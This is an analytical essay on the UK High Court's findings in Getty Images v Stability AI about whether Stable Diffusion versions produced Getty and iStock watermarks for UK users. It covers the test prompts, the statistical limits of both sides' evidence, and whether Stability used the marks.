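The judge admitted that these chats were not always easy to follow, but she found that Stability had removed watermarked pictures from SD XL's training data before release. Brox's evidence supported this only indirectly. SD XL's model card did not describe any filtering, so he could only assume that the filtering had improved. The later models rarely drew watermarks in Getty's tests, which suggested to him that few watermarked pictures remained in the data. Mr Auerhahn, who had taken part in some of the chats, agreed under questioning that watermarks had been "too prevalent" in SD XL. Getty's lawyers had shown him only messages from before the release and did not ask him when the problem occurred, so the judge took him to mean during development.

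## Which prompts count as real use

Both sides ran Stable Diffusion to show the judge what its users would see. Getty's tests produced dozens of watermarks, while Stability's produced almost none. They had tested many of the same versions, so the difference came mainly from the prompts. Both sides agreed that Getty's test pictures could help its case only if the prompts behind them resembled what real people type.

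### Getty's tests

Professor Farid ran Getty's experiments with Fieldfisher, Getty's solicitors. They tried versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0, 2.1, SD XL 1.0 and 1.6. Emma Varty, a solicitor at the firm, chose or wrote most of the prompts, which were of four kinds:

- Verbatim prompts were captions from Getty's websites, copied word for word. Varty picked them at random from the captions in Getty's American lawsuit, which she used as a convenient public source. All were long news captions. One, about Barack Obama welcoming François Hollande to the White House, ran to more than 60 words.
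- Reworded prompts were Getty captions that Farid had asked ChatGPT to rephrase.
- "Inspired" prompts were Varty's own, loosely based on the captions. One had Fred Smith of "Brittingham Hotspur", an imaginary football club, celebrating a win over Arsenal.
- Invented prompts were mostly short and contained "news photo" or "vector art", phrases that Varty understood might bring up a watermark. Examples are "Obama, news photo" and "Vector art spaceship".

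The High Court judgment gives the number of watermarked pictures that Getty put in evidence from these tests:

| Version | Verbatim | Reworded | Inspired or invented | Of which "news photo" | Of which "vector art" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| v1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| v1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| v2.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| v2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 22 |
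| SD XL 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the 95 pictures had an iStock watermark, all from "vector art" prompts, and the other 92 had a Getty Images watermark. These totals count pictures and do not measure how often each version produced a watermark, so the equal totals for v1.4 and v2.1 do not mean that the two versions were equally prone to watermarks. Farid accepted that watermarks became less frequent as he moved through the versions.

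SD XL and v1.6 produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce them. These later versions could still produce them, however, because Getty found four watermarked pictures in separate tests for its claim about copied photographs, which it later dropped. SD XL produced one of the actor Donald Glover, with a distorted watermark, from a verbatim caption. Version 1.6 produced three of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One of the Gabba prompts contained Getty's name, which put that picture outside the case. The other two prompts were a verbatim caption and a reworded one.

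### Stability's tests

For its first set of prompts, Stability drew 1,000 at random from part of *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), a public collection of 14 million pictures and 1.8 million different prompts. The collection came from Stable Diffusion's server on Discord, a chat platform, where people typed prompts for a bot running version 1 of the model. Stability ran its sample on v1.4, v2.1, SD XL 1.0 and v1.6, making 4,000 requests to each, and got no watermarks.

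For its second test, Stability used 525 prompts that customers had typed into Getty's own AI image generator and that matched Getty captions. It made about 2,100 pictures with each of the same four versions. Getty admitted that these pictures also showed no watermarks, with one possible exception, in which Farid saw two very distorted watermarks in the bottom right-hand corner.

Both sides used Getty captions, but probably of different kinds, which may explain why this result differs from Getty's. Varty's were long news captions that Getty's side believed were in the training data. The customers' prompts only had to match five or more words of any caption on Getty's websites, and nearly half were shorter than ten words.

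Stability's third body of evidence was a sample of 10,000 prompts that real users of SD XL 1.0 and v1.6 entered through DreamStudio or the Developer Platform on three days in March and April 2025. Getty chose the dates and agreed to the method. Stability used the sample to survey what people type, not to count watermarks.

Stability's first test found no watermarks in 4,000 requests to v1.4, although Stability had accepted that v1.1 to v1.4 produced plenty of them. Because the test missed them in v1.4, it is weak evidence that the other versions don't produce them.

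### Why neither side had measured the odds

Professor Brox described Getty's experiments as an "adversarial attack", but did not mean this as a criticism. Researchers often search for prompts that make a model produce unwanted output, as in the Carlini study's search for memorised photographs. Brox considered Getty's tests valid as "a proof of existence", meaning they showed that such prompts could be found. Farid likewise said that he had wanted to learn if and when the model would produce watermarks, and that his results could not show how likely a user was to get one.

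The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Farid accepted that the choice of prompts was a reasonable explanation for the large number of watermarks, since Getty's side had used Getty captions on models trained on Getty pictures. He did not have the data to say how large this effect was.

Stability's 1,000 prompts were at least an attempt to estimate the probability, because real users had written them, but Brox said that a million would have been better. He also agreed that the test probably understated the problem, because DiffusionDB "may be a little biased towards artists". Wang and colleagues similarly warn that their prompts came from people using the model before its public release, who were probably AI art enthusiasts and whose style might not represent beginners. Common phrases included "highly detailed", "intricate" and the name of the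 artist Greg Rutkowski. Someone who wants a photograph for a business presentation would probably write something closer to a stock picture caption, and so run a higher risk of a watermark.

Farid acknowledged that a test large enough to measure the probability of a watermark was possible. Stability also held more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had made, which Getty could have searched or sampled for watermarks. In June 2024 Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be "incredibly expensive". Getty then decided not to ask for the pictures. The judge pointed out that Getty had the burden of proof and could not complain later about evidence it had chosen not to use. She made no finding on the probability in any situation.

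### What a result of zero can rule out

The calculation in this part is the author's, not the court's. It uses the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

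The rule follows from the chance of getting no events. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, which means p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time.

For Stability's 1,000 prompts, the upper limit is 0.3%. Counting prompts is safer than counting the 4,000 requests, because pictures made from the same prompt have similar chances of a watermark.

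Even a rate of 0.3% would amount to a large number of cases at the scale of DreamStudio, for which Stability AI (2022) reported 170 million images in October of that year. At the default setting of four images per prompt, that is about 42.5 million prompts. The table compares four possible rates.

| Share of prompts that give a watermark | Chance that 1,000 prompts give none | Expected number among 42.5 million prompts |
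|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 425,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 127,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 4,250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 43 |

Stability's test therefore rules out a watermark on one in every 100 prompts of this kind, but not on one in 10,000. At that lower rate, the test would find no watermark nine times out of ten, even though thousands of DreamStudio prompts would have produced one. Even a million prompts without a watermark, the number Brox mentioned, could not rule out about 128 DreamStudio prompts that produced one. The court had no figure for the UK share of use. If it was 1%, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 43 prompts in the UK produced a watermark, and Getty needed only one user for each kind of watermark.

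The true number of those watermarks could still be zero. The limits apply only to people who write prompts like those in DiffusionDB. The 170 million pictures date from the first two months after the public release, so they are evidence about v1.4 but not about later versions. *Missing data as data* explains that a count of zero becomes better evidence of absence as the sample approaches the whole population. Stability's 1,000 prompts were about 0.002% of the estimated total for DreamStudio alone.

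### Captions as prompts

Most of Getty's watermarked test pictures came from prompts that were verbatim or reworded captions, so Getty needed to show that real users type such prompts. Farid said in his report that using captions from a stock picture website was "not an anomalous way" to use an image generator. He had looked through the Discord channel of Midjourney, a competing generator, and gave a picture of the industrialist Ratan Tata as an example. Under questioning, he accepted that the Tata prompt was not a verbatim caption and said he thought he had found none on the channel. He also agreed that Midjourney was not a particularly useful comparison.

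Getty had better evidence from its own generator, which it launched in 2023 and trained on its licensed pictures. Andrea Gagliano, who directs Getty's AI work, produced a list from 470,000 prompts that customers had entered since the start of 2024. In 690 of them, five or more words matched a caption on Getty's websites. She chose a minimum of five because a shorter match would not fairly suggest copying. Stability accepted that some of Getty's customers used captions as prompts, but denied that Stable Diffusion's users did the same.

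Its lawyers tested this by comparing Gagliano's list with the sample of 10,000 Stable Diffusion prompts. The 690 matches were 0.15% of Getty's total, or about 15 in every 10,000. Gagliano accepted the following figures when Stability's side put them to her:

| Length of matching prompt | Getty's generator, per 10,000 prompts | Stable Diffusion, per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words or more | 15 | 1 |
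| 10 words or more | 8 | 0 |
| 15 words or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20 words or more | 3 | 0 |

The one Stable Diffusion match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write without having seen Getty's website. The real gap was probably wider, because Getty's 470,000 prompts were in all languages while the 690 matches were only in English. Gagliano agreed that the two groups of users behaved differently, and that the point her evidence was meant to support was "demonstrably wrong". Getty hardly mentioned that evidence in its closing arguments.

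The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If Stable Diffusion's users had copied captions as often as Getty's customers, fewer than one in 100,000 random samples of 10,000 prompts would have contained at most one match, by the author's calculation. A more likely reason is that Getty's customers use its generator on websites where the pictures come with captions.

But some people could still have pasted Getty captions into Stable Diffusion. By the rule of three, finding no genuine copies in 10,000 prompts is consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would be more than 12,000 prompts on a service with 42.5 million. The sample also covered only SD XL and v1.6 in 2025, whereas almost all of Getty's caption-based watermarks came from versions released in 2022, when people may have written prompts differently.

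Getty argued in its final reply that the sample was too small. The judge gave this little weight because Getty's solicitors, Fieldfisher, had themselves proposed five sets of 2,000 prompts. They later warned that the sample would have limited value, but agreed to it "in the interests of pragmatism and proportionality". The judge concluded that there was no evidence that anyone, anywhere, had used a verbatim caption in Stable Diffusion and got a watermark. The full prompt was known for eight of the pictures Getty had collected from the public, and there was no evidence that any of those prompts matched a Getty caption. Getty had to prove that such use had happened, so the judge did not need proof that it hadn't.

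Stability asked the judge to find that none of the 1,000 DiffusionDB prompts was a Getty caption or a reworded one. She declined to go that far because Stability had not explained how it had checked.

The judge rejected the reworded prompts along with the verbatim ones. She reasoned that they required even more effort from the user, who would have to find a caption and then rephrase it, perhaps by pasting it into ChatGPT. Brox said that rewording should make little difference to the chance of a watermark, which depends on the concepts in the text. The judge accepted this and treated the case for reworded prompts as dependent on the case for verbatim ones.

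Brox's point could also have helped Getty. If the concepts matter more than the wording, a user who has never seen a Getty caption could get a watermark by describing a similar scene. Getty argued that users were likely to write something close to a caption on their own. But it offered no evidence of anyone doing so, and in closing it said only that a user "may" copy or amend a caption, which Stability did not dispute.

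Varty had written the inspired prompts in Getty's house style, with a person, an action, a place and a full date, mostly in the American order. The judge thought a real user would write this way only if they knew Getty's captions and wanted to imitate their grammar without copying them. Most of these prompts also asked for a picture of real people at an event that never took place. She found no evidence that anyone had written such prompts and received a watermark.

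Varty's evidence did not help to show that any of these three groups of prompts was realistic. She said her only aim was to get watermarks, and that she would have kept using a prompt that gave ugly or absurd pictures if it worked. She accepted that ordinary users want pictures that look good. But her aims did not settle whether the prompts were realistic, and the judge then considered each kind separately.

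### "News photo" and "vector art"

The judge accepted the invented prompts because she had examples of real people using the same phrases. Getty's collection of pictures from the public included two examples for "vector art". On 27 August 2022, five days after the first public release, one user asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon capture equipment, and one of the four resulting pictures clearly had an iStock watermark. Another user's "vector art" picture dated from January 2023, though nobody could tell which version of the model had made it. Asking for vector art was also within the model's intended scope, so Stability could not call the request eccentric for falling outside it.

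The evidence for "news photo" was thinner. Getty had one real example, the prompt "Old donald trump behind bars in a jail, news photo". The resulting image had a Getty watermark, but it came from version 1.5, which was not part of the case. Varty did not know who had made the image or why they had added the phrase. The judge could still use the prompt as evidence of how people write prompts, since that does not depend on the version.

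The judge combined this example with Farid's evidence about Midjourney. He had seen users add the same stock phrases, such as "85mm lens" and "ultra realistic", to every prompt because they had found these produced the pictures they wanted. She inferred that someone wanting a very realistic picture might well use "news photo" in the same way. Stability accepted that a user "might" do so, but objected that Getty had not counted how often anyone did.

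Stability also objected that pictures of real people and current events were outside the model's intended scope. The judge replied that this meant only that the developers had not designed the model for such pictures, and that it would not stop people from "playing around". DiffusionDB, the collection Stability used for its own test, strongly supports her. Wang and colleagues counted more than 65,000 pictures from prompts containing "Donald Trump" and more than 48,000 from prompts containing "Joe Biden". They also found prompts for invented news scenes, including some from the war in Ukraine. This evidence also weakens the scope objection to the inspired prompts, but it does not explain why anyone would imitate the grammar of a Getty caption.

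The judge therefore required little evidence for a short phrase and much more for a caption. A single picture from the wrong version of Stable Diffusion was enough to show real use of "news photo", because a user could plausibly type two such common words. Someone who pastes in a 60-word caption about a state visit has probably visited Getty's website first, and Getty had no example of a Stable Diffusion user who had done that.

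Only 17 of the 95 watermarked pictures in the table of Getty's tests came from prompts that the judge accepted as representative. Of those, 14 came from prompts with "news photo" and three from prompts with "vector art". She dismissed the rest as the product of "wilful contrivance". The 17 pictures did not show how likely a watermark was or what it would look like on a real user's screen, and none of them came from SD XL or v1.6.

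## Which versions were found to show watermarks to UK users

The 17 test pictures that the judge accepted as realistic came from Getty's legal team. To succeed on the threshold question, Getty also had to show that at least one real user in the UK had received a generated watermark. It had no such user to bring to court and relied on pictures and complaints from several countries. Most of the people they came from had not said where they lived or which version they were using.

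The High Court found it more likely than not that UK users had received watermarks from v1.x and v2.x, though not both marks in each case. It found that Getty had failed to prove this for SD XL and v1.6.

### Why each version and each mark needed its own answer

The judge had to make separate findings for each version, because the training data differed, and for each of the two marks, because they have different owners and tend to appear in response to different prompts. Getty's tests of v2.x had produced only Getty Images watermarks.

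A court normally judges infringement as of the date the defendant began using the sign, but nobody knew when each version had first produced a watermark. The judge therefore assumed that any infringement began when the version was released. She used August 2022 for v1.x and that November for v2.0, then the middle of 2023 for SD XL and November of the same year for v1.6. Stability called this undisciplined because it treated the release of a model as use of a sign, but Stability did not suggest another date.

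Taylor Wessing (2025) was disappointed that Stability had not argued that the infringements were too trivial to count, since UK courts have rarely considered that argument. The firm thinks the argument could affect liability or remedies where infringing pictures are rare, and that evidence of how rare they are would then be very important.

### The iStock pictures from 2022

The judge counted 26 watermarked pictures among those Getty had collected from the public. Stability accepted that Getty had not consented to these, unlike the test pictures. But in its written case, Getty named a version for only six of them, five from v2.1 and one from SD XL. For the others, the judge had to try to work out the version from the date.

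The judge inferred that one of v1.1 to v1.4 had made the four "vector art" factory pictures, though she could not tell which. A Reddit user, NealJMD, posted the pictures on 27 August 2022, when only those versions had been released, and commented that the model had put the iStockPhoto watermark "all over it". In reply, one user reported a few unreadable Getty Images watermarks, and another reported "awful lots of watermarks" even after listing "watermark" as a negative prompt, which tells the software what to leave out.

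The second group of iStock pictures reached Getty through its customer message system on 1 October 2022. An American user had found a prompt that put an iStock watermark on "well over 50%" of the results and attached several examples. The judge also attributed these to v1.x, because Stability's own court documents suggested that the unofficial version 1.5 came out after that date. Getty had never pleaded the dates of either group, but the judge saw no real unfairness to Stability, which had already conceded that v1.x produced watermarks.

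One date in the judgment is hard to reconcile with this. The judge attributed the picture of Donald Trump behind bars to version 1.5, but also noted that The Verge, a technology news site, had used it in an article on 15 September 2022. If both statements are right, some people had access to version 1.5 before October, and it could have made the October iStock pictures too. If the Trump picture came from an earlier version, Getty had a real "news photo" watermark from v1.x, which would have been better evidence than the judge thought. The attribution of the factory pictures is safer, since they appeared only five days after the first public release.

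The judge also counted the email telling Emad Mostaque about xaroth's complaint among the most persuasive evidence on iStock. The complaint described a pattern across all "vector art" prompts, of which the factory and the October pictures were individual examples.

### The Getty Images pictures from v2.1

The evidence for v2.1 was more direct because the users had named the version or posted on its page. Getty relied on four pictures from three users and conceded that the watermark on a fifth was too blurred to support a claim.

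The first image showed a musician. The prompt is unknown, but the user posted the image on Reddit under the caption "getty images, really? Stable Diffusion 2.1". One person replied that the same had happened to them, and another called it a "common problem with 2.x+". A third said that watermarks came up often when the prompt did not specify a style. This fits the experts' view that Stability's test understated the problem because it used DiffusionDB, which has many style words. Another user pointed out that v1.x produced watermarks too.

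The second came from the prompt "photo of two girls hugging". The person who generated it wrote on Reddit that the AI had tried to make a Getty Images watermark without being asked to, and found this "mildly interesting".

The other two pictures showed a Japanese temple garden. A user posted them on the Hugging Face page for v2.1 on 27 December 2022. The prompt was "japanese temple garden with blooming sakura and kami" (sakura are cherry blossoms and kami are spirits). The user reported that half the results had something like Getty's grey stamp, and that a faint version remained even with "text" as a negative prompt. They asked whether the developers could train this out of the next version.

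These prompts undermined Stability's argument that watermarks came only from contrived prompts. They were short, did not resemble Getty captions and did not contain "news photo" or "vector art". Professor Brox accepted that they had none of the features he had said would make a watermark more likely. The judge wrote that this was true of all three prompts, but she had recorded the musician's prompt as unknown, so the point rests on only two. She saw no reason to think that the users had chosen their prompts to produce a watermark.

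### Reports that the judge could not use

Many of the other reports could not be matched to a version in the case. At the start of the trial, Getty produced a table suggesting a likely version for each unidentified picture, but by the end Lindsay Lane KC accepted that few of these suggestions would help. Some pictures might have come from version 1.5. Others might have come from either v1.x or v2.x, which did not help because Getty had to prove its case against each separately. Two pictures from 10 March 2023 and the steampunk musician probably came from SD XL before its release.

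Some might not have come from Stability's models at all:

- On 28 August 2022 an American sent Getty a watermarked picture of a group of women, but complained about "AI systems like Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney" without saying which had made it.
- In February 2023 a Reddit user asked why Stable Diffusion drew such accurate watermarks, then revealed that the picture came from Playground, a service with no connection to Stability.
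- In March 2023 a user in Latin America reported a picture from "Stable Diffusion Online", which the judge thought was also unconnected.

One sceptic in the Playground discussion had made a "ridiculous amount of images" and never seen anything like a watermark. This does not contradict the other reports, because the sceptic avoided the standard models and anything resembling a stock picture, and so was less likely to see one.

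Getty weakened its evidence by withholding the names and contact details of the people who had written to it. It called none of them as witnesses, and Stability could not call them either. The judge accepted the messages as proof that real users had received images with watermarks, but nobody could ask the senders which version they had used or how they had accessed it.

For v1.x, only pictures made through Stability's own services counted, because Stability was not responsible for downloads of the model. Nobody knew how the maker of the factory pictures had accessed the model, but the customer who emailed a complaint to DreamStudio on 2 February 2023 was plainly using Stability's website. The customer did not name a version, and the judge used the email as evidence against both v1.x and v2.0, although a single watermark could have come from only one of them.

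### From users abroad to users in the UK

Getty could not show that any of these users were in the UK, but the judge accepted its argument that users' experience abroad was good evidence of what happened there. Neither expert had distinguished between countries, and Stability gave her no convincing reason to think that the model behaved differently in the UK. Emma Varty, Getty's solicitor, had also generated images with watermarks in the UK. Taylor Wessing adds that in later cases, foreign images will help only if people in both places use the same versions.

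This established that a UK user could get a watermark from an ordinary prompt. Getty still had to show that at least one UK user probably had, which depended on how many people used the model through the relevant routes. Stability argued that its share of use was small, citing an article in Everypixel Journal. The article estimated that people had made 12.59 billion pictures with Stable Diffusion and models based on it in about a year, and that 690 million of these, less than 5.5%, came from Stability's official channels. UK users made an unknown fraction of those 690 million.

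The judge replied that a small fraction of such a total was still likely to be a very large number of pictures. A rough calculation, which is the author's and not the court's, supports her. Suppose that 1% of DreamStudio's estimated 42.5 million prompts up to October 2022, or 425,000, came from the UK. If each has a chance p of producing a watermark, the chance of at least one watermark is:

1 − (1 − p)^425,000

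This passes 50% when p is about 0.0000016, or one prompt in 613,000. The true rate for v1.4 was almost certainly far higher, because so many users had seen watermarks within weeks of its release. Even if the UK share was a hundredth of what this example assumes, one watermark in about 6,100 prompts would be enough to reach 50%.

The inference is weaker for v1.2 and v1.3, which counted only if people had accessed them through Stability's programming interface. The judge gave no figure for how many people had done so. Her finding for those versions relies more on the general evidence about v1.x and on Stability's concession that watermarks in those models were "non-trivial". Stability added the caveat that the concession covered the whole world, but this did little to help it because the judge had found no difference between the UK and elsewhere.

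### The findings

| Version | Getty Images watermark shown to a UK user | iStock watermark shown to a UK user | Main evidence from outside Getty's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4 | Yes | Yes | Factory and October 2022 pictures for iStock; Trump picture and DreamStudio email for Getty Images; Stability's concession |
| v2.0 | Yes | No | DreamStudio email; Reddit comments about "2.x+" |
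| v2.1 | Yes | No | Musician, two girls hugging and Japanese temple garden; Stability's concession |
| SD XL | No | No | None after release |
| v1.6 | No | No | None |

A "no" in the table means Getty had not proved its case. The judge made no separate finding for v1.1, which Getty had not tested, but she later considered infringement for v1.x as a group. She also found, in case it later became relevant, that at least one UK user who had downloaded v1.2, v1.3 or v1.4 would have seen both watermarks.

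The finding for v2.0 has the least evidence from real users of any of the positive findings. Nobody identified a picture from a member of the public as v2.0 output, so the judge relied on three things together: the DreamStudio email, Getty's two "news photo" pictures, and signs that v2.1, which continued v2.0's training, had the same problem. She thought Stability's own tests of v2.1 were too small to change her mind.

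The negative finding on iStock watermarks for v2.x also depended on the uncertainty about which version produced the "vector art" picture from January 2023. It might have come from v2.0, v2.1, v1.x or version 1.5, and the judge refused to guess.

Stability's internal chats played a smaller part in the judge's findings than ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) suggests. It describes the evidence from real users as modest and mainly dependent on inferences from those chats and on Stability's concession. The judge did say the concession was important for both v1.x and v2.x. But when she listed the evidence that had persuaded her on each watermark, she cited user reports, the realistic test prompts, the expert evidence and the DreamStudio email. The chats mattered more to her findings on SD XL, where they helped Stability.

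The judge's statement that there was no evidence of a single UK user generating either watermark applied only to SD XL and v1.6. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reported it without that limit. If it had been true of every version, Getty would have lost the whole trade mark claim at this point.

Stability tried to challenge the findings of UK activity, arguing that the evidence could not support them. The judge refused permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court of Justice). She called her findings "neither wrong nor rationally insupportable" and pointed to Stability's own concessions.

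### Why the later versions were different

Getty asked the judge to infer that SD XL and v1.6 generated watermarks because the earlier versions had. She refused for three reasons. First, Stability's messages showed staff removing watermarked pictures from the training data before SD XL was released. Second, nobody had found a watermark that either version had generated for a real user after its release. She found the absence of Reddit posts especially striking because users had posted there about the earlier versions. Third, Brox could explain the test results only by assuming that the filtering had improved.

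Getty could answer that the filtering was still imperfect, since its separate copyright tests had produced a few watermarks from these models. The judge accepted that some watermarked pictures had probably stayed in the data, but she did not know how many, or whether they were enough to affect an ordinary prompt. The watermarks Getty could rely on came from caption-based prompts, which she had already rejected as unrealistic.

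Her conclusion that Getty had not proved its case is sound, but she went further and inferred that the filter must have been good enough to "preclude the possibility" of watermarks except from contrived prompts. The evidence better supports a large fall in the number of watermarks than their disappearance. In the example above, one watermark in 613,000 prompts was enough to make a UK case more likely than not, and no experiment in the trial was nearly large enough to rule out a rate that low. For v1.6, she had no direct evidence about the filtering and inferred that it was like SD XL's.

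### Whether users simply threw the pictures away

Getty argued that users had not reported watermarks because they delete spoiled pictures and try again. It compared this with the difficulty of finding customers confused by a similar brand name. Those customers often do not know they made a mistake, and courts do not require evidence from them.

The judge agreed about the deleted pictures but rejected the comparison. A judge may rely on her own opinion to decide whether a sign is likely to confuse people, but whether somebody in the UK received a watermark from SD XL is a matter of fact, which she could not settle by imagining how a consumer would react.

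Another objection to Getty's explanation is that users of the earlier versions had the same reasons to throw their pictures away, yet some still complained on Reddit and Hugging Face or wrote to Getty. If the later versions had been just as prone to watermarks, some of their users should have complained too. Heather Cameron, Getty's director of legal risk mitigation, said that staff and lawyers had searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit for such complaints. Getty also had 700,000 customers, its websites had 145 million visitors every quarter, and its marketing team dealt with customers at least hundreds of thousands of times a year.

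The lack of reports about the later versions is good evidence that watermarks had become much rarer, but weak evidence that they had stopped appearing. Suppose that 20 people had reported watermarks from the earlier versions, and that users of the later versions made as many pictures and were equally likely to complain. If watermarks had become ten times rarer, one would expect two reports, and the chance of none would be about 14%. If they had become a hundred times rarer, the chance of none would be about 82%. People may also have stopped reporting watermarks once Getty's lawsuit had made them widely known, which would weaken the evidence further.

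Two of the Reddit posts before the court were made after the release of SD XL. On 31 October 2023 a user posted a picture with a very distorted Getty Images watermark, but did not say which version had made it. In August 2024 another user asked how to remove a blurry watermark from the corner of a picture, but did not attach the picture or mention Getty or iStock. Either post could have involved an older version, since people who had downloaded one could keep using it.

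### The 243 million pictures that nobody examined

The 243 million DreamStudio pictures that Getty chose not to request might have contained better evidence, since DreamStudio had offered both SD XL and v1.6. The parties had agreed that Stability should disclose documents on the circumstances in which the model produced watermarks. But Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, objected that handing over so many pictures would be disproportionate and that Getty had not explained how it would analyse them.

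At the trial a year later, Getty argued that it would have acted differently if Stability had openly claimed that UK users did not receive watermarks. The judge was not persuaded. Stability had always said that Getty's test pictures were contrived, which should have warned Getty that it would need real ones. A claimant also has to prove a disputed fact even if the defendant, like Stability, declines to admit it rather than denying it. The judge also noted that Getty had given up the pictures, apparently because of the cost, despite stressing throughout how important the case was to its business and to the public.

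Getty has some reason to feel aggrieved, because Stability first argued that handing over the pictures would be too burdensome and later relied on the lack of real examples. But Bird & Bird quoted 472 hours for the transfer, which is less than 20 days, and Getty did not need the whole collection. The judge pointed out that Getty could have asked for a sample.

Getty also had much more to gain from a search than Stability did. If 300,000 randomly chosen SD XL pictures had shown no watermark, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, have been as high as one in 100,000, enough to make a UK watermark likely on a busy service. A single watermarked picture from an ordinary prompt would have given Getty the real example it lacked for SD XL or v1.6. If Stability's records had also linked that picture to a UK account, it would have settled the threshold question for that version and mark.

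## Whether the developer or the user is responsible

Getty proved that UK users received watermarks from v1.x and v2.x. To hold Stability liable, Getty also had to show that Stability had supplied the version in question and was using the sign when the model generated it. The court found that Stability was not responsible for the v1.x downloads, but that it was using the sign.

### Who released the first versions

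Stability admitted that it had offered v1.x through its programming interface and v1.4 on DreamStudio. The dispute was about downloads from CompVis's GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Neither side called a witness who could explain how the model came to be published there. Getty relied on a statement in Stability's Defence that it had "launched" Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and on emails and chats from that summer.

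Emad Mostaque's messages showed that Stability was closely involved. On 28 June 2022 he told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". A month later he wrote that the model would come out on both CompVis's and Stability's GitHub pages. Getty argued that he was raising money, setting the launch date and deciding on the branding, as he would for Stability's own product.

The High Court thought the messages showed a collaboration. On 8 August Christoph Schuhmann of LAION described the coming announcement as a "cooperative" effort by Stability, LAION, CompVis and a fourth group, and nobody in the chat disagreed. In its announcement two days later, Stability said that Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach had led the work. The Stability GitHub page that Mostaque had planned did not yet exist. On its own page, CompVis thanked Stability for a "generous compute donation" and called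 the weights "research artifacts".

The v2.0 release that November is good evidence for the judge's reading because it shows what Stability did when it published a model itself. Stability sent users to "our GitHub" and appeared on the licence as a copyright owner. Rombach was working for Stability by then, but had not been in August.

Stability's funding did not make it liable either. The judge followed the Supreme Court's decision in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*, under which someone who pays for, commissions or even procures another person's infringement of a trade mark or copyright does not directly commit that infringement. Such a person can sometimes be jointly liable with the infringer, but Getty had expressly given up that argument, as a court order of 28 March 2025 recorded. Getty therefore had to prove that Stability itself had published the downloads, although its evidence of funding,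 planning and publicity was much better suited to a claim of joint liability.

Getty also asked the judge to draw a conclusion from the absence of Mr Vencu, a Stability employee who had provided computing services to the research teams and taken part in some of the chats. She agreed that he might have had useful evidence. But a witness's absence can only strengthen a case that already has some evidence behind it, and she thought the documents weighed against Getty's.

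Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, had warned of this confusion in the chat of 8 August, because the open academic model and Stability's commercial service had the same name. He said that if someone made horrible pictures with the academic model, which lacked the service's safeguards, the difference might be hard to explain. He suggested a separate name for the academic model, but both kept the name Stable Diffusion. A watermark that v1.4 produced on DreamStudio could therefore count against Stability, while one produced by the same weights downloaded from CompVis could not.

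### What it means to use a sign

Lewis Silkin's *Trade mark liability in the age of generative AI* (2026) argues that none of the examples of use in the Trade Marks Act clearly fits AI-generated pictures or text. The judge therefore turned to a test that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) developed for online businesses and that English courts still apply.

Under this test, a company uses a sign only if it does so in its "own commercial communication". It must behave actively and have direct or indirect control over the act that amounts to use. The user's point of view also matters, and Lewis Silkin describes this part of the test as whether a well-informed and reasonably observant user might believe that the company is marketing the goods in its own name and on its own account.

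Stability relied on the judgments in which the CJEU had worked this out:

- In *Google France*, the case about search keywords, Google stored the trade marks that advertisers had bought as keywords, organised the display of their advertisements and took the money. The court held that the advertisers might be using the trade marks, but that Google was only allowing them to do so.
- In *L'Oréal v eBay*, sellers put other companies' trade marks in their offers on eBay's marketplace. The court held that the sellers were using the marks and eBay was not.
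- In *Daimler*, a garage had once been an authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer and had advertised this online. When the arrangement ended, it tried to have the references removed. The court held that the garage was not responsible if the advertising provider ignored its instructions, or if other websites with which it had no dealings published the references on their own initiative.
- In *Coty v Amazon*, Amazon stored and sent out Davidoff perfume for an outside seller. The court held that storing goods counts as use only if the company storing them intends to sell them itself. It added that only someone with control over the use can effectively stop it.

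Getty called these cases exceptions that depended on their facts. In each, the court could identify another business that had applied the trade mark or left it in place, but there was no such business when Stable Diffusion generated a watermark.

English courts had already held a platform liable. In the case Lewis Silkin calls *Swatch v Samsung*, Samsung lost because it was too closely involved in marketing digital watch faces that infringed Swatch's trade marks. Mrs Justice Smith took her summary of the test from the Court of Appeal's judgment in that case, so Stability could not assume that a company escapes liability just because it supplies the technology.

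### Who controls a watermark that nobody wants

Hugo Cuddigan KC, for Stability, suggested to Professor Farid that the model was a tool and that a more detailed prompt gave the user more control. Farid said this was only partly true, because users choose the prompt but not the training pictures or any filters on the prompt and the output. He said that if the developers had never trained the model on pictures of dogs, he could ask for dogs all day and never get one.

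He then compared the model with Adobe Photoshop, where someone painting a picture has complete control because they place every pixel. Stable Diffusion users can describe the picture in as much detail as they like, but they lose control over what comes out once they push a button. The judge accepted this evidence.

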